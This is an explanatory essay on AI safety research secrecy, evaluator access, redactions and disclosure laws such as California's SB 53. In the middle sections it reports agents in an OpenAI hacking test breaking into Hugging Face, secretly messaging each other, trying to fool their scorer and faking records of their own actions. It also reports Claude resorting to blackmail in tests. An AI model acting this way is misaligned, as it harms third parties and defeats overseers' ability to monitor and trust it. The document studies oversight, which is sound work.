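*On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that leading companies keep some safety research private, but much less certainty about why. It considers ordinary explanations, such as a lack of time, and deliberate "safety hoarding" for commercial gain.

Lack of time is probably the main reason safety work goes unpublished. Turning an internal result into a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model. Much safety engineering consists of small improvements to known methods, which may not seem worth writing up. The essay's author thought such reasons likely accounted for most unpublished safety work. There is little direct evidence for this, mainly remarks like the Anthropic researcher's about effort. If time is the main obstacle, companies could publish more through short research notes, as Anthropic does on its alignment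 blog. Notes would help much less if managers were deliberately withholding results.

The dual-use explanation has clearer examples, especially where the danger comes from attackers. In December 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematics that could break encryption, and OpenAI restricted its own work on the subject to people who needed to know. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Free Press Journal published *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. On the day the story broke, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, one of the areas Chen had reportedly told staff to avoid, and said the results had no practical consequences for current security systems. Even when companies agree that a subject is dangerous, they may disagree about which results are safe to publish.

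There is less evidence that companies withhold safety methods to avoid making rivals' models more capable. A commenter on the essay suggested that companies would not want to publish scalable oversight by default because it is so useful for building better models. But work on human feedback, which includes scalable oversight, was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count of published papers. Companies may still have left out the most valuable details.

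More named people have described concern about reputation than any other motive. Adler and Kokotajlo said it affected work on the risks of advanced AI, and the Financial Times' sources said much the same about papers that made Gemini look bad. Openness can bring bad publicity. After Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail and contacted the authorities in tests, one commenter saw many news articles vilifying the model and thought the press was punishing the only company that published such research. Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present the behaviour as a feature, but the company's system card had called the more extreme cases concerning. These accounts don't show how often reputation decided what was published, since a manager who blocks a paper may give a different reason or none.

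Deliberate hoarding has the weakest evidence. The essay suggests several ways in which a company might profit from it:

- It could advertise itself as the only safe choice for business customers.
- It could wait for stricter laws and then comply before its rivals can.
- It could hold a result back until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit.
- It could hide a method that works but costs too much, so that nobody asks why it isn't using it.

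None of the staff quoted in the essay describes a company withholding a finished safety method for one of these reasons. The closest example is the reported Google embargo, which was meant to protect a competitive advantage but wasn't specific to safety. Waiting to publish is also risky, since a rival may discover the same method and publish it first.

A commenter raised a more basic objection. Business customers care whether a model leaks their data or breaks their software, but they have little reason to pay more for a slightly lower risk of catastrophe, since a catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever company they had bought from. The commenter added that any customers who did care about humanity as a whole should also reward a company for sharing its methods. The author replied that ordinary and catastrophic failures are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's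 computers for its own purposes costs that customer money and may also be a sign of something much more dangerous. Hoarding is therefore most plausible for methods that prevent failures customers can see, and least plausible for research on risks they never encounter.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

The best evidence that firms treat safety knowledge as a commercial advantage comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues asked people at these companies why they rarely shared crash data. One interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would also be the first to reach the market. Another complained that many autonomous cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly collecting the same data. Participants also feared sharing data because the way a firm stores and labels it can reveal key parameters of its machine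 learning models, a risk AI companies would recognise.

*On closed-door AI safety research* treats this as a precedent for AI, but the comparison fails in important ways. A self-driving company must demonstrate that its cars are safe before it can put them on the road, so knowing how to make them safe helps determine whether it can sell them at all. Language model developers face no such general requirement. If a law allowed only demonstrably safe models onto the market, companies might become more reluctant to share the methods that let them pass.

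Crash data also differs from AI safety research because it takes years of driving to collect, while a new way of training or monitoring a model can often be explained in a few pages. The closest equivalent at an AI company is probably its collection of attacks on its models and records of misuse. The interviews show what people in the car industry believe, but they aren't evidence that anyone at OpenAI or Google thinks the same way.

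Sandhaus and colleagues suggested a compromise that may transfer better. Policymakers could separate knowledge essential to safety, which companies should share, from design details that companies could keep private. Universities could act as trusted intermediaries, and incentive schemes could help pay for collecting the data.

### Sharing with competitors in private

AI companies already have a private channel for some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up in 2023, announced an agreement between all its members on 28 March 2025. The agreement is voluntary and limited to members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

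- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as prompts that get round its refusals or ways of poisoning its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

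Safety techniques aren't on the list, so under these terms a company could warn its competitors that a model had learned to act autonomously in a dangerous way but not tell them how to prevent it. The full text of the agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it covers more or what happens to a member that shares nothing.

In practice, members seem to have shared somewhat more. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It didn't describe the protocols or name the companies that had provided them. Members had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on handling prompts in biology and computer security that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work. The Forum said its arrangements protected intellectual property and complied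 with competition law.

The choice of subjects makes commercial sense, because companies face many of the same attackers and a list of jailbreaks reveals little about how anyone trains a model. But a company would want to keep a fix for reward hacking from the Forum's other members, because they are its competitors. A private channel between rivals therefore works best for research that companies withhold because it could help attackers or bring bad publicity. *On closed-door AI safety research* similarly suggests that legal and communications staff might let other companies see research on existential risk that they would not want the public to read.

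The agreement also leaves out several important developers, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. In a May 2026 policy brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing, which suggests it considered the existing incentives inadequate. A commenter on the essay wanted to know the Forum's budget, staff numbers and record before judging whether it had any real influence, and the essayist conceded that he had relied mostly on the Forum's own account.

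### When researchers talk to outsiders

Research also spreads through conversation. The former OpenAI employee who described the Superalignment team's freedom to publish said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help companies in the same area share research. Safety ideas can spread this way without a paper or a formal agreement, but this depends on staff knowing what they are allowed to say.

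In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni had been working on a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he had removed company secrets from the proposal and got permission before discussing it with Greenblatt. All three denied sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denied leaking any to the press.

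OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and had not been fired for raising safety concerns. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company mentioned a breach that went beyond what the researchers had described but gave no details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang's case also differed from the others, since she said the company told her it was about her access to an executive's email.

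The researchers feared the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wanted companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI is right, because researchers who can't tell which details are secret may share nothing to be safe.

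## Can outside evaluators see the secrets without spreading them?

AI companies invite outside evaluators to test their models and check their safety claims. To do this well, an evaluator may need information that the company hides from competitors. A company can share secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but the evaluator's job is to publish conclusions, and its staff may later work with a rival. Evaluators also have secrets they want to keep from the company.

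### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict using sets of information. Call the owner of the model M and the evaluator E.

- I_M and I_E are the sets of things that each party knows.
- P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator. P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner.
- R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator needs from the owner. R_M is the part of I_E that the owner needs from the evaluator.

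There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, because the evaluator then needs something that the owner wants to hide. There is also one if P_E and R_M overlap. If both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An AI company may want to hide its model's weights, architecture or training methods. The evaluator mainly wants to hide its test questions, because a company that sees them could train its model on them. Revealing some questions about cyberattacks or weapons would also be dangerous. The evaluator may even need to hide how it calculates the score. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut its cars' pollution only during the test. An AI company would not need such software, since it usually knows when its model is being tested and controls the model throughout.

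The owner, for its part, needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and storing confidential material safely.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 unpublished questions that test whether a model can help attack a power grid. The evaluator needs to know which version of the model it is testing and whether the company trained that version on similar tasks. The company will identify the version but won't show its training tasks. It also wants to read the evaluator's prompts to check that they stay on the agreed subject.

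| Set | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| P_M, what the company hides | Weights, training tasks |
| R_E, what the evaluator needs | Model version, training tasks |
| P_E, what the evaluator hides | The 200 questions |
| R_M, what the company needs | The 200 questions, the evaluator's security measures |

The training tasks are in both of the first two sets and the questions are in both of the last two, so both sides have the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary could help. In this example, it could compare the questions with the training tasks and check that the questions stay on the subject. If 30 questions closely matched training tasks, the evaluator could score the model on the other 170. Neither party would see the other's material, but the company would have to give up some control and both would have to trust the intermediary.

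Most evaluators instead send their questions through the company's API, so the company could record all of them. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but an evaluator may have no way to verify this. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 and withheld their fully private set. Evaluators have little power to demand better terms because the company can refuse the evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could shift too much power to evaluators and put the company's security at risk.

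Evaluators may also have reason to tell companies more about their methods. After the evaluator METR, then part of an organisation called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a company often knows best how to test its own model, but they would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows.

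The sets describe only two parties, but companies also worry about everyone who reads the evaluator's report. A company may be happy to show METR a training detail that it would never show Google. That detail causes a conflict only once METR starts writing its report.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.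 About 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how to fool the program that would score their work.

The investigators saw much that OpenAI hides from customers. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

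The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data.

This nearly left the investigators with a seriously incomplete picture. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. On their second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 but found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

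OpenAI then used a simple search to collect nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited them back for a third visit. This time they matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the data. They also learned for the first time that some agents had successfully faked records of their own actions, which a report written after the first two days would have missed. The sampling test is a good technique for confidential reviews because it lets outsiders detect missing evidence without searching a company's systems, as long as they can trust the list of messages.

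### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

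OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, and details about how often the agents' computing environments reset. Where an agent mentioned how much of its budget was left, the report has a placeholder such as "very large budget left". Readers can still follow the agent's reasoning without the report revealing to competitors how long OpenAI lets its agents work.

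Other redactions make the analysis harder to check. The resets erased some of the evidence, and Wijk and colleagues estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was lost. One of their calculations had given 7.5% of the agents' running time, which they thought overstated the lost activity. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers have to take the correction on trust. The difference is too small to change the main findings. The missing context about training could matter more to readers who want to know whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

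A statement at the front of the report says that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They explained that METR depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their substantive claims. Disclosing this was useful because readers could not have detected this kind of influence from the redactions.

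The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI had also dictated the terms of the investigation before it began, limiting its scope to the week of the attack. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

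METR had wanted outside investigators to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would have brought investigators much closer to OpenAI's training recipe. Agreeing on a narrow scope can therefore protect more secrets than redaction, but readers will know about the limits only if the investigators list the excluded questions, as Wijk and colleagues did.

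### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Late that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but did not specify how the reviews should work.

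Both companies offered less in private negotiations than in their public statements. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The two people said the companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person familiar with the matter.

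The companies also worried that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to non-public information, could take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but employees might speak less openly to an evaluator while a colleague is watching.

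The second proposal could be difficult to carry out because there are few qualified evaluators. METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder. For a May 2026 report on the risks of agents inside companies, four of these companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. If the restriction applied to whole organisations, METR could not embed staff at two companies to compare them. If it applied only to individuals, METR could use separate teams, but it would need more people.

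Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. It had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what access Faculty would have and how Faculty would report its findings.

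OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Redaction is a narrower power than approval, which lets a company block a report because it dislikes the conclusion. In practice, the two powers can be similar, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such terms with business partners, but those partners don't usually have to report to the public.

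Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The accounts of the talks suggest that independent control and broad access conflict, because the more access a company gives an evaluator, the more secrets it could lose by giving up control of the report.

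### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information. All three had been closely involved with the METR report, according to thezvi. OpenAI reportedly suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outsider who was one of the report's three authors.

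OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three for raising safety concerns, and they deny sharing anything confidential. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

Neither side has made the information at issue public, so outsiders can't judge whether METR needed it or whether it would have helped a competitor. If it did concern an unreleased architecture, OpenAI could not easily publish its evidence without exposing the secret.

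The researchers want clear rules for working with outside groups. These rules could list the subjects staff may discuss freely and name someone who can quickly approve the rest. A written record of each approval would protect both the employee and the company if they later disagreed. It would also help the evaluator, who may not know when an employee has shared more than the company allows.

Balesni has since described watching outside auditors negotiate that same week for small improvements in access, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised them access like an employee's. When Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate, nobody had a good answer.

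### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research and METR test models for dangerous behaviour. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. The table draws on the terms thezvi quotes, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

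| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | The first phase covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
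| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw reasoning | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These terms are better than strict editorial control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the fear that evaluators will move straight to a competitor.

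Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Without the records, it would have to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined. The rule guards against gossip and accidental leaks, but it also gives OpenAI considerable power over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

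A more serious gap in Transluce's terms is that Transluce could not have published results about the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

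Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The three dismissed researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, according to thezvi, who thinks the projects are worthwhile but don't fulfil it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company decides so much of what the investigators see. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because the agreements still give outsiders evidence they could not get by testing a public model.

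### Confidentiality agreements and graded access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that AI companies can share sensitive information with auditors, as companies already do with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. It recommends matching access to the audit's purpose. A few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, while their colleagues saw less.

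The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest it can rule out significant deception. The proposal recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. It recommends the second, which requires more non-public information and a review of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading firms. The third and fourth were not yet feasible in January 2026.

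The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it is to reach the highest level. OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. But to rule out deception, they would have needed a way to check OpenAI's records directly.

Evaluators have already gained access to leading models under confidentiality agreements. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, with access to the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's post. Lawyers can identify trade secrets, but communications staff also protect the company's reputation, so confidentiality is a weaker reason to require their approval.

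A contract can also make a known technical leak acceptable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the answer probabilities that can reveal a model's width, but forbidding them by contract to calculate it. The company might also be able to detect an attempt, because calculating the width requires a distinctive pattern of queries.

Contracts work less well for ideas. An evaluator who learns that an unusual training method succeeded can't forget it, and a company may struggle to prove that a rival got the idea from the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between audit and industry jobs, in either direction. These periods delay the transfer of knowledge, which may be enough in a field where techniques age quickly.

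Companies can also ask outsiders to review an experiment without repeating it. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models, when it tested how dangerous someone could make them by retraining them. Over several weeks, it shared its test results and details of its retraining method with reviewers, then changed the method on their advice. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the infrastructure to run such experiments. Reviewers can catch a poor design this way, but they depend on the company to carry out the experiment correctly.

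### Making redactions easier to judge

A note that marks a redaction is easy to write and reveals little. It is most useful if it describes what kind of information is missing, why the company removed it and whether the removal affects the conclusion. Wijk and colleagues did this for several passages. But readers still had to trust their judgment of how important the missing material was, and Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged that they wanted companies to stay willing to cooperate.

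Someone who took no part in the negotiations could check the redactions by reading the full report. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This is better than appealing to the managers who made the redactions, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

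It also suggests that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to show to an auditor. The Hugging Face investigation gives reason for caution. The investigators had far too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and in one case did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators caught these errors by looking at the transcripts, which an auditor who saw only the summary could not do.

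### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Technical methods could reduce how much the company and the evaluator need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. The company could load its model into the enclave, the evaluator could load its questions, and the enclave would release only the agreed result, such as a score. In the power grid example, the evaluator would learn how the model did on the 200 questions without seeing its weights, and the company would never see the questions.

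Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Trask and colleagues in 2024 that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture, though not its weights, to the evaluator. That would be a serious drawback for a company that wants to keep its architecture secret. An earlier proposal by the same group would let evaluators run their own analysis code on a private model or dataset, but the company would have to read and approve the code first, which would expose the evaluator's methods.

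A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a model evaluation, it could work as follows:

1. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, from which nobody can recover the weights.
2. The evaluator sends a question, and the company runs the model.
3. The company returns the answer with a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it.
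4. The evaluator checks the proof without seeing the weights.

A company could use the same fingerprint to prove that its customers receive the model that evaluators tested. But the two auditing designs that Bucknall and colleagues examined let the company see the whole audit, including the evaluator's questions. The researchers knew of no work on proving that a company isn't recording what evaluators send through its API.

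The reviews of OpenAI's leading models in 2026 relied mainly on contracts, controlled access and redaction. Enclaves and proofs suit tests with fixed questions and a score, which investigations rarely have. Wijk and colleagues first searched the transcripts for deception in general and missed the faked records. They found the records only after following up on that search and designing a new one, which they could do because they had the transcripts.

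## What does the law let a company withhold?

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to disclose some safety information. All three let companies leave trade secrets out of what they publish. The rules differ most in whether a government official sees what a company left out.

### Three sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 word for word.

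The EU's AI Act sets its own obligations for general-purpose models. A company can meet them by following a Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes as voluntary, or show compliance another way. The table uses the Code's safety chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025), which applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

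| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rules apply since 2 August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from 2 August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results for each new model | The same, but the framework must go into "detail" | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
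| What it may remove | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Must it explain a removal? | Yes, as far as the secret allows, and it must keep the original for five years | The same | No |
| Does a regulator get the full text? | Not routinely | Not routinely, though a state office could add this rule | Yes, unless national security law forbids it |
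| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* for California, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* for New York, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) for the EU. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not repeal either state law, but a successful challenge or a new federal statute could override them.

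### Do the laws require companies to publish safety techniques?

California requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures the company then takes, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and it can do this in a system card.

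None of the three sets of rules requires a company to publish a safety technique in enough detail for others to use it. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its safety measures. New York's wording is stricter, requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, but nobody has yet had to apply it. A company could write that it uses a classifier to block requests for help with biological weapons, and give the classifier's error rate, without explaining how to build one.

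Of the three sets of rules, the EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to disclose their safety methods. A company that signs it has to keep a detailed description of its safety measures, but only the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can ask for it. The public gets a high-level description. The Code's introduction mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but does not require it. A company that found a reliable way to prevent reward hacking could therefore comply with all three and keep the method to itself.

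Other developers can't learn much from incident reports either. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals each year from 2027, leaving out trade secrets. The EU Code requires much more detail, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis that covers the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. These reports also go to the authorities and don't have to be published.

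The public learns least about models that a company uses only internally. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature, an amendment removed risk assessments of these models from the public disclosures. Companies instead send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months. Under these rules, the public would have no right to see a risk assessment of a model like the internal one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

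### Who checks a redaction?

If a company invents a cheap way to test models for dangerous abilities and blacks out the paragraph about it in its framework, California's SB 53 requires it to add a note explaining the redaction. The note might say that the company removed a testing method because competitors could copy it. But the law doesn't define what counts as a sufficient reason, and it doesn't require the company to show the state the paragraph. The attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the rules, for up to $1 million per violation, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

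An employee could supply that reason. SB 53 bars contracts that stop safety staff from reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The provision doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators or researchers, so it wouldn't settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals.

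An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required companies to send state authorities their redacted safety protocols and let the authorities request the full ones, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The final version has neither provision, but it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks.

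A bill introduced in New York in May 2026 would go further by requiring each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year and show it the unredacted documents. The verifier would check whether the redactions were lawful and publish a summary, and the state could inspect the full report. Companies could choose their own verifiers until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other, and would then have to use accredited ones. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* reproduces the text and lists the bill as still in committee. A California Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 with annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

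### What the EU's regulator can see

A company that signs the EU Code has to give the AI Office its full model report by the time it puts the model on the market, though it can get an extension of up to 15 business days. The report should include developments that could change the risks. The Code's examples include new architectures that substantially improve capability or efficiency, and a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. The office can also request a detailed description of the model's architecture. For example, it could ask a signatory for the actual number of layers, whereas OpenAI told the public only that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

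*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act's principle as giving more sensitive information to narrower audiences, under confidentiality. Authorities and companies that build on a model get more information than the public, which is entitled to a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. *Article 78* of the Act (text hosted by the Future of Life Institute) requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, with some exceptions.

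This arrangement helps only if the regulator can understand what it receives. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recruit leading technical staff. They praised Britain's AI Security Institute for hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People with that background are best able to judge an architecture, but they may later return to the industry, a problem companies also have with embedded evaluators.

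Secrecy claims can also obstruct other parts of the AI Act. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may label basic facts about how a system works as proprietary and so avoid explaining them.

### Leaving things out without redacting them

A company in California has to explain what it redacts, but not what it chose to leave out when writing the document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The passages it quotes on capability thresholds contain no redactions, and they are so general that there is little to redact. For example, a model meets Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to increase the expected harm "at severe scale". A competitor learns nothing about Gemini from this, and an outsider can't tell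 which test result would cross the threshold. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check.

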